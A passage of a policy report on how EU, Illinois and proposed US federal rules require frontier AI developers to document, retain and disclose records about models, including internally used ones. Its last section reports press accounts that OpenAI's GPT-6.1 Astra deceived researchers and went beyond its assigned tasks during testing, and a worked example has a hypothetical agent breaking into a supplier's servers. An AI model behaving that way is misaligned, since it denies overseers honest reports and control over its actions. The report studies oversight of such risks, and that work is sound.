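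More companies have signed the code than owe Model Reports, because the chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, although others may sign it voluntarily. The list of signatories is also shorter than it was at the start, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported some 26. The Commission's page does not explain the difference, but companies can withdraw at any time.

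Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and the September list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three can still have duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they sign, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

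A non-signatory does not have to write a Model Report in the Code's format. The European Commission expects it to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission says it will typically need more detail from them, including about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle. A non-signatory could therefore, but only if officials ask, tell them more about which earlier versions its models were built from than a signatory routinely does.

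Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. The office can use such requests to follow up on a vague Model Report or to question a company that never wrote one.

### What the public can see

Signatories send the full Model Report to the AI Office, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Measure 10.2 commits them to publishing a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Signatories can leave out details that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

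The word "necessary" leaves room for disagreement. Outside researchers could argue that publication is necessary for nearly every major model because they can find mistakes that a company and a small government office would miss. A company could answer that the AI Office already has the complete report and can use it to assess the risks.

No company appears to have published a document labelled as a Model Report, or as a summary of one, by early December 2026. System cards are the nearest public equivalent. OpenAI's framework equates Model Reports with California's transparency reports, which companies have to publish, but the requirements are very different, and a system card can satisfy SB 53 without the random samples, six-month plans or description of internal versions that the Code requires. OpenAI separately promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting.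 *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the company's system cards, published specification of model behaviour and governance frameworks as support for the Code, but cites no public Model Report.

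## Documents kept for the EU AI Office and how long they must last

A signatory gives the AI Office its Model Report without being asked. It keeps most other documents about a model in-house until the office requests them. These include fuller technical descriptions, test results from the training period, incident files and security records. The signatory must keep some of them for ten years and others for five, while the rest have no stated retention period.

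### Ten years of technical documentation

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, list the main documents in Measure 10.1. A signatory must draw up and keep up to date detailed descriptions of:

- the model's architecture;
- how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows;
- the evaluations it conducted under the chapter, with their strategies and results;
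- its safety mitigations.

It must retain this documentation for at least 10 years after it places the model on the market.

Measure 10.1 also commits signatories to "keep track of" the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, along with their processes, their measures and their reasons for relying on a particular practice. They don't have to collect this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. If a committee lets an internal model start training runs, the record of that approval could stay in meeting notes and staff messages for years.

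It is unclear whether the 10-year period covers these decisions. The sentence on retention comes before them and refers to "documentation", so a company could argue that the period covers only the four descriptions. The AI Office could answer that a company cannot compile what it has deleted. I expect that answer to succeed while the model is in use, but it doesn't establish how many years a company must keep records of the decisions.

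The Code's transparency chapter requires a more standardised record. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter*, provide a Model Documentation Form, which signatories can fill in or replace with a document containing the same information. It must be ready when the company places the model on the market. Several of its fields resemble those of a checkpoint registry:

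| Field | What the company enters | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier and the names of publicly available versions | Versions that only staff use |
| Authenticity | Evidence of the model's origin, such as a hash of the files it distributes or the web address of its service | Hashes of checkpoints it keeps to itself |
| Release dates | The first release anywhere and the first in the EU | The date when internal use began |
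| Dependencies | Any models "previously placed on the market" that it modified to make this one | Unreleased parent models |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It would identify checkpoints well, but the form requires one only where available, and a company that offers its model as an online service can give a web address instead. The dependencies field is even less useful for this, because the invented company fine-tuned its assistant from a base model it never released and so would enter "N/A" for the assistant's parent.

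A signatory must update the documentation when relevant information changes, including when it updates the model, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model reached the market. One form can cover several public versions of a model, so the commitment is looser than the documentation for each model version described in Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's overview. Officials who request information receive it "in its most up-to-date form", so they would need to request the 2027 edition to learn what a company wrote that year.

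The end date stays the same for every edition of the form. If the company places its model on the market on 1 December 2026, it must keep them all until 1 December 2036. Under the Commission's broad definition of a model, a version released in 2029 from the same pre-training run is still the same model, so the company would have to keep that version's first form for only seven years. New York's repealed duty would have allowed for later versions, because its five-year period began only when the company stopped deploying the model.

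Both chapters are based on a binding rule, *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act. It requires every provider to draw up technical documentation and keep it current, including the model's training and testing process and its evaluation results. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. According to Oliver and Bommasani, the transparency chapter covers the annex's first section, which applies to general-purpose models in general, and Measure 10.1 covers the second, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The first section, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*, includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

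Article 53 does not specify how long the provider must keep any of this. The Act's 10-year rule is in Article 54, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, and the representative must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for 10 years after the model is placed on the market. An American company's representative must do this even if the company refuses to sign the Code. A European company needs no representative, so if it refuses to sign, neither article sets a fixed period for it.

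### The framework and tests during training

Signatories also write a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's counterpart to California's frontier AI framework. They must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. In the earlier example, the company notified the Commission in mid-January of a model it released in December, so it would have to confirm its framework by mid-February.

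Each update to the framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office therefore builds up a copy of every version, whereas SB 53 lets a company discard a superseded one.

At least once a year after release, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing, the company must assess whether it followed its own rules and cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". An official would learn more from that list than from most of the other documents. However, the Code commits companies to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so officials would have to request the assessment.

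The framework must also describe and justify "trigger points", the moments at which the company runs a lighter evaluation, often an automated one. A company can base them on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the computing power used to run the model, or affordances such as new tools. Suppose the invented company chooses one every 2 × 10^25 operations. Its base model took 1.2 × 10^26, so the training run would include:

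(1.2 × 10^26) ÷ (2 × 10^25) = 6 evaluations.

The Code does not require a separate report for each lighter evaluation, but Measure 10.1 covers all evaluations "conducted pursuant to this Chapter", which on a natural reading includes the lighter ones. The company should therefore have a detailed description and a result for each of the six. Together, these records would show how the model's abilities grew during training, and they are the closest thing under the Code to a record of test results by checkpoint.

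The company does not have to name the checkpoint it tested, save its weights or keep transcripts. The lighter evaluations are also exempt from the Code's standards for full evaluations, which include reproducibility. The record may be more useful when the trigger is an amount of compute than when it is a calendar date. "At 8 × 10^25 operations, the model completed 9 of the 20 stages" identifies one moment in the run, and an engineer could probably find the matching checkpoint if it still existed. If the record gave only "April", the result could refer to any of a hundred checkpoints.

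### Incident records

The Code's recitals explain that companies have to collect some information before a serious incident happens because information about what could have led to it is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of the incident. For instance, an AI agent's logs might be on several machines that each delete old files automatically.

Under Measure 9.2, a signatory must track, document and report at least the following, to the best of its knowledge:

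- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and the victims;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved, and the available material on its involvement;
- the company's response, and what it recommends that authorities do;
- a root cause analysis, including the model's relevant outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed;
- patterns from monitoring after release that may be connected, such as data on near misses.

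The first report can omit the last two items. Its deadline depends on the harm, and the period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
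| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Suppose the invented company's agent breaks into a supplier's servers on 1 March 2027 and the company finds out on 10 March. The first report is due by 15 March and the first update four weeks later. If the company resolves the incident on 3 May, the final report is due by 2 July.

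The Code's cybersecurity category does not require injuries or $1 billion in damage, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit it much more easily than it fits SB 53. Whether it would qualify is still arguable, because the Code does not define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

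Measure 9.4 requires the company to keep, for at least five years, all relevant information it gathered about an incident. The five years start on the date of the documentation or the date of the incident, whichever is later. If the company finishes its root cause analysis on 2 July 2027, it must keep the analysis until 2 July 2032. The period does not depend on the model's release, and the commitment covers incidents throughout the model's lifecycle.

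Records of near misses have less protection. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The required patterns come from monitoring after release, so an agent that almost escapes during internal testing may leave nothing that the company must keep for five years. Samwald and colleagues recognise that information can be lost, but they don't specify which raw logs a company should save before an incident, or for how long. A company that deletes agents' logs after 30 days could be unable to explain an incident it discovered on day 40, and officials could then cite the recital as evidence that its tracking was inadequate.

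### A list of storage locations

Appendix 4 contains the Code's nearest equivalent to a registry. Signatories must protect unreleased weights, and one objective of that protection is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The listed way to meet this objective is a secure internal registry of every device and location where the company stores weights.

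A list of locations differs from a list of checkpoints because it counts places, not models. Suppose the company keeps 40 checkpoints on three storage clusters. The location registry could have three entries and a checkpoint registry would have 40. The two would also react differently to ordinary events:

| Event | Location registry | Checkpoint registry |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers save a new checkpoint on the first cluster | No change | One new entry |
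| They copy an existing checkpoint to a fourth cluster | One new entry | A new location in an existing entry |
| They delete 39 of the 40 checkpoints, leaving one copied to all four clusters | No change | 39 entries marked as deleted |

The location registry also contains nothing about a checkpoint's parent, test results or use. The stated objective arguably requires more than the listed measure, because a security team that knows only that a cluster holds "weights" cannot notice that one copy is missing. To account for every copy, a company has to record which weights are where. But under the Code's wording, a company can comply by listing only where weights are stored. It can even omit that list if it adopts another measure that achieves the same objective and justifies the choice in its Model Report.

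Records of access are better. The company must explicitly authorise each person and piece of software that can reach unreleased weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication and check the authorisations at least every six months. It must also set up alerts for copying of weights to devices it doesn't manage. Because software needs authorisation, the list of authorised users should include AI agents that can reach the weights of other models. The Code treats AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

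These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Recording deletions is useful in practice, though the Code does not require it, because a company needs to know that it deleted every copy of a checkpoint before it stops protecting it. Companies can phase in the security measures as a model's capabilities grow, so an early checkpoint may have lighter protection.

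A larger gap comes from an exemption for any model less capable than at least one that anyone can download. Each version of a model is compared separately, so as downloadable models improve, more of a company's old checkpoints and small distilled models fall outside Appendix 4, and the company may drop them from its location registry. This makes sense for security, since a thief would gain little from them, but it is less helpful to an investigator who wants to know which old model generated the training data for a new one.

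The security records have no retention period of their own. Measure 10.1's list of information to be kept for 10 years includes safety mitigations, such as filters and refusal training, but not security mitigations. Last year's access list, for example, is probably among the information a company compiles on request, if the company still has the list.

### When the ten years never begin

The 10-year period starts when the company places the model on the market. For a model that never gets there, the start depends on the unsettled question of what counts as placing it there:

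| What happens to the model | When the 10 years start |
|---|---|
| The company releases it in the EU in December after six months of internal use | December, or June if the company's own use counts |
| The company makes a new internal copy of that model four years later | The same date, if the copy counts as the same model |
| Staff in the EU use a model from a new pre-training run, and the company never releases it | The first day of use if own use counts, otherwise never |
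| The company abandons the model during training | Never |

If own use does count, as the European Commission's questions and answers suggest for some models, the period for a model that the company later sells would begin in June instead of December. Oddly, it would then also end six months sooner.

If the 10-year period never starts, there are three ways to read the commitment. The company might have to keep the documents forever, because the 10 years would never end, but it is hard to believe that anyone intended this. Or it might have no duty to keep anything. The most sensible reading is in between. Measure 10.1 separately requires a signatory to draw up its documentation and keep it up to date, in a sentence that does not mention the market. So while staff are using the model, the company should have a current description of its tests and safeguards, assuming the chapter covers the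 model at all. Once staff stop using the model, the company could delete the description immediately.

A company might never complete the Model Documentation Form for a model that never reaches the market, because the commitment to complete it applies "when placing" a model on the market. The framework's annual assessment also runs from market placement. If a company abandons a model after alarming test results, the AI Office could therefore have an early notification and some framework updates, but no lasting right to the results. The company would have to keep incident records for five years if the tests had caused a serious incident. Starting the retention period at the date of each document, as the incident rule does, would largely solve the problem.

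### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or any additional information necessary to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The additional information could include a location registry, an access list or a list of internal versions, even though no measure commits a company to hand these over. It is less clear whether a company must create a list it doesn't already have.

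The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its work. Before making a formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue".

The Commission can test a model itself if the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that employees have. For a model on sale in the EU, this could include the copy that does not refuse any requests. The Commission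 can also order the company to stop logging the evaluators' activity so that it cannot watch the tests, which would leave a gap in the company's record of who used the model.

Officials cannot evaluate a model after its weights are deleted, and the Code does not require a company to keep old checkpoints. The company's duty to protect a checkpoint ends once it has securely deleted it. If the invented company deletes the version that broke into the supplier's servers, officials can read the root cause analysis but cannot reproduce the behaviour to check the analysis.

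The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The requests it sent to AI companies from late August show that it was willing to move beyond dialogue quickly.

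If the Commission finds a problem, it can require a company to correct its documentation, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

### Fines and the time limit for imposing them

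The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Act's grounds for a fine fit record-keeping failures better than those in SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to comply with a request for a document, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A provider that never drew up its technical documentation has infringed Article 53. It is harder to say whether a provider that drew it up but deleted it too soon can be fined, because Article 53 sets no retention period and the Code is voluntary. The provider would argue that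 it cannot hand over a document that no longer exists. The Commission could reply that the provider was negligent in deleting a document it had promised to keep, and that this caused the failure to comply with the request. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, though Article 101 does not specify how.

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuing or repeated, from the end of it. A request for documents, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed 10 years, excluding any time when a case about the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.

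These limits can outlast the retention periods. Suppose the invented company commits a single breach in March 2027 in connection with its agent's attack on the supplier. The Commission first requests documents in March 2030, which extends its deadline for imposing a fine to March 2035. In 2033 the Commission realises that it also needs the incident file, but the company was free to delete that file in July 2032.

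## Illinois's audit law and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act

Illinois is the third state to regulate frontier AI developers and the first to require them to hire independent auditors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, doesn't list the records companies must keep about their models, but companies will need evidence to show auditors that they did what they promised. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to keep much of that evidence for five years. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

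### How an audit creates a need for records

Suppose the invented company promises in its framework to assess the risks of every model before the model gains access to the company's training code. To check this, an auditor needs to know which models gained access, when each did, and when the company assessed each one. No statute requires a company to record these facts, but without a record of them the auditor has to take the company's word or report that the promise could not be checked.

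The list of models matters most. Say that 40 internal versions gained access, the company never assessed two of them, and the auditor picks 10 of the 40 at random. The chance of picking at least one of the two is:

1 − (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

An auditor who checked all 40 versions would find the two that were not assessed. But if the company hands over a list of only the 38 it assessed, the auditor will find nothing wrong, however many they check. A careful auditor would therefore compare the list with another record, such as the training system's access logs. A company that expects this has good reason to keep something like a checkpoint registry, at least for the versions its framework covers.

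The pressure depends on what the company's framework promises. If it promises "appropriate review" of internal models, almost any meeting note will satisfy an auditor, so mandatory audits give companies another reason to promise less.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit duty covers large frontier developers, which Illinois, like California, defines by thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Large developers must hire an auditor every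 year, but the Act sets no deadline for the finished report, so the first findings may not appear until late 2028 or later.

The audit covers compliance with section 10, which contains most of the duties that Illinois took from California: the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries, the ban on misleading statements and the five-year retention of redacted information. Incident reports fall under a different section, but the auditor can still check whether the company handles incidents as its framework describes.

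The audit clearly covers internal use. As in California, a company's framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, and the company must follow it. The auditor also checks the internal-use summaries, which California officials largely have to take on trust. If an Illinois company sends no summary in April, the auditor can ask whether it had made an assessment. But Illinois copied California's phrase "any assessment", so it is also unclear in Illinois whether a company has to make one.

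The auditor's report must describe whether the company "has substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and how well the company's internal controls work. The report does not have to judge whether the company's framework is adequate, so a company whose framework permits reckless internal use could pass.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move away from relying solely on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. The law does have an auditor check compliance, but the auditor will still work mainly from the developer's documents, since the Act does not require new testing of models.

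### What the auditor sees and what the company keeps

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, it can require the auditor to read everything on its premises and forbid them to take notes, make copies or remove anything. Once the auditor leaves, the evidence may exist only in the company's files. The audit report must describe the audit's method and "the nature of the information reviewed", so a later reader might learn that the auditor saw test results for internal models without learning what the results were.

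The company must keep the full report while "a frontier model is deployed" and for five years afterwards. The Act doesn't specify which model, so a company that always has some frontier model on sale might have to keep every audit report indefinitely. A company that only uses its models internally never deploys one in the Act's sense, so it is unclear when its five years would start, or whether it has to keep the report at all. The rule covers only the report, so apart from redacted information, the company can delete the assessments, approvals and logs that the auditor relied on.

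Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials who request access also receive the report with redactions.

A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. As in California, the law lists no penalty for failing to retain a record. But if a company destroys redacted information too early and the deviation is material, the next auditor must describe it. The company must then publish the finding unless it can justify a redaction. California has no equivalent to this mild sanction.

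### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill has five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It is a stand-alone measure based on part of the broader Great American AI Act proposal (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge.

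The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, each of which adds duties to the one before:

| Tier | Who would belong to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the preceding 36 months | Framework, registration, annual audit and internal-use summaries |
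| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for large developers is much lower than the states' thresholds. A laboratory that had revenue of $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on its models would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, one that spent $20 billion on models for its own research and sold almost nothing would not fall into either of the upper tiers.

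Registration would resemble New York's, requiring details about the company and its owners but no list of models. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit closely follows Illinois's, including the retention period for the report, but it would check only compliance with the framework, not the internal-use summaries or the retention of redacted information. However, the auditor would have access to "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials. An auditor who can search the storage system directly has much less need to rely on the company's own list of checkpoints.

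The bill is stricter than the state laws on internal use in several ways. A framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, even if that use is not "extensive". By default, a large developer would send the Under Secretary "a summary of an assessment" of risks from internal use at least every three months. The phrase "an assessment" implies that the company must have made an assessment, while "any assessment" does not. The bill also treats stolen weights or loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

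A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it violated any of these duties, including by failing to keep an audit report or failing to keep redacted information for five years from publication.

### Verifiers and their supporting files

The bill's most demanding records rule would require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its framework, as an auditor would, but would also judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were adequate. It would report at least every six months, and the bill expressly extends the verifier's work to risks from internal use.

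Section 5(l) would require both the developer and the verifier to keep each unredacted report "and materials supporting the report" for at least five years after the assessment is complete. In the earlier example, a model completed 14 of the 20 stages of a simulated attack. If the verifier's report relied on that score and the assessment was completed on 30 June 2029, both would have to keep the evidence for the score until at least 30 June 2034, whether or not the company ever released the model. This requirement is closer than any current state law to the test-record duty that New York repealed.

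The bill doesn't define supporting materials. They would presumably include test results and logs that the verifier used, but perhaps not records of an alarming experiment that the company never showed the verifier. It is also unclear whether the company would have to save the tested model's weights. The Under Secretary could later order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but nobody could repeat the tests if the company had deleted those weights.

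Enforcement also differs between developers and verifiers. Section 5 lists no penalty for a developer that breaks the retention rule, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. A verifier that failed to keep its files could lose its licence, so it may be more likely than the developer to keep its copy.

Another part of the bill would give companies a strong reason to record lineage. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could order a suspension of its development, release or internal use. The order would also cover every model made by modifying that model's weights, and any later model trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, unless it provided otherwise.

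Suppose an order named the invented company's base model on 1 March. The order would also cover the assistant and the copy that refuses nothing. It could cover a smaller model distilled from the assistant's outputs if the company trained that model in April, but probably not if training had finished in February. To comply, the company would have to know which models were derived from which, and when. Each day of a violation could cost up to $10 million, and a person who wilfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

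### Objections to mandatory audits

Companies can reasonably object to the cost, since they would pay the auditor and their engineers would spend time finding out which model version ran where. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take at most 1% of the annual revenue of any company the Illinois law covers, but some companies of that size lose money, and separate state and federal audits would overlap. To address the overlap, Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead, if that law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Much of the remaining cost comes from reconstructing events afterwards, which a company can avoid by recording them as they happen.

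Leaks are harder to deal with because the protections against them weaken the audit. An Illinois company can stop its auditor from copying anything, which keeps weapons-related test results in one place but leaves no outside copy if the company later deletes or alters them. The FRONTIER Act would create an outside copy, but thieves could target that too. As a compromise, the verifier could keep only hashes of the most dangerous files. It could then detect changes to a file but could not recover a deleted one.

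Illinois also requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed such standards over many decades and AI safety has nothing comparable. This matters less for a compliance audit, since an auditor can check whether an assessment took place before a model gained new permissions without settling how to measure danger. The lack of standards is a serious problem for the federal verifiers, because the bill defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed method for weighing the two.

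Supporters can answer that standards usually develop through practice and that the necessary institutions have begun to appear. In September California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state frameworks for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same month, the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that included a promise of independent external auditors. The FRONTIER Act would allow for a slow start by giving companies a year to hire a verifier once the first one with spare capacity is licensed. Even if the early verdicts were poor, better-equipped experts could later review the retained files.

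In both systems, the company chooses and pays its examiner, which makes independence a problem. Both texts bar financial interests between a company and its auditor, and payment that depends on the result. The federal bill would add licensing for verifiers, but it would also shield them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This shield might attract firms to a new and risky business, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

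### Pre-emption and the bill's prospects

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The meaning of "new" is unclear. If it means obligations created after the bill becomes law, the California, New York and Illinois laws would survive. If it means anything beyond the federal duties, large parts of all three could become unenforceable. The word "enforce" favours the second reading, because it suggests that Congress would be displacing existing laws.

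That second reading could also mean a gap in coverage. Pre-emption would apply on enactment, because the bill sets no later date for it, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

The FRONTIER Act might not preempt state record-keeping rules. The first area it preempts covers "disclosure by a developer" to a state or anyone else, and a rule that made companies keep a list of checkpoints in their own files would require no disclosure. Companies would probably argue that such a rule is still preempted because it exists only to support disclosure or audits. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, which should protect investigations like the one California's Attorney General opened into OpenAI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations.

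The bill's pre-emption has no end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have limited it to three years, and that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In October Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would have pre-empted some state laws, including SB 53. Safety advocates called that draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic replied that it would revise the pre-emption language, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

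The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the Act lapses, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an exit poll gave AI and data centres heavy weight when choosing a candidate, but that the form of any federal legislation is unclear. They expect that states may move faster. For now, Davis Wright Tremaine consider the three state laws a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

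## Models used internally before release or never released

In 2026 frontier developers tested and used several models that were not available to the public. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its launch, and by August they were relying on a stronger model that the company did not plan to sell. Most of what outsiders know about these models comes from the press and from reports the companies chose to publish. Filings under California's SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders can only infer whether a company made them and what they contain.

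### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI saw this behaviour during internal testing, where the model tried to deceive the company's researchers.

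These accounts show that OpenAI tested the model, but not that staff used it for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes new controls on the internal use of "Astra and similar models", including encrypted checkpoints and "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This presumably means staff cannot start using a model until it passes. GPT-6.1 Astra was almost certainly similar enough to need the evaluation, so OpenAI probably has an alignment result for at least one of the model's checkpoints. The model might have passed and still been unfit for release, since a company can accept more risk when supervised engineers use a model than when millions of customers do.

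Suppose, as seems likely, that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded the computing thresholds in both California and the EU. The main duties would then have applied as follows:

| Document or duty | Did it apply to GPT-6.1 Astra? |
|---|---|
| California transparency report | No, because OpenAI never deployed the model |
| California internal-use summary | Yes, if OpenAI assessed catastrophic risk from using the model internally |
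| California incident report | Probably not, on the public facts |
| California's five-year rule for redacted information | No, unless OpenAI redacted results for this model from a document that SB 53 made it publish |
| EU notification | Yes, if the model came from a new pre-training run |
| EU Model Report | No separate report, but possibly an update to the one for GPT-6 Astra |
| Ten years of EU technical documentation | Only if the model counts as a version of GPT-6 Astra, or if internal use counts as placing it on the market |

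The internal-use summary is the only California document that would probably have mentioned the model, and even it may not have. An alignment test that shows a model lying about its work isn't necessarily an assessment of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have cancelled the release because of such a test without having to summarize it for Cal OES. If OpenAI then assessed whether the same behaviour inside its own systems could cause a catastrophe, it had to send Cal OES a summary of that assessment.

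If the model had subverted OpenAI's controls by deceiving researchers during an ordinary coding task, OpenAI might have had to file an incident report, but it would have been the first to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

In the EU, OpenAI's duties for GPT-6.1 Astra depend largely on whether it came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra. The name suggests that it did, though companies choose names partly for marketing. If it did, the European Commission's guidelines treat the two as one model. Assuming that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September, its Model Report should have outlined the next six months of development, including any version planned for October. The AI Office could therefore have known about GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before newspapers reported on it. If staff then used the new version, OpenAI might also have had to update the report,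 because risk assessments under the Code of Practice take into account a model's most advanced versions.

If GPT-6.1 Astra came from a new training run, OpenAI should have notified the Commission early in that run, but it never had to write a Model Report. Once staff stopped using the model, OpenAI could probably delete the results that led it to cancel the release.

### Mythos Preview

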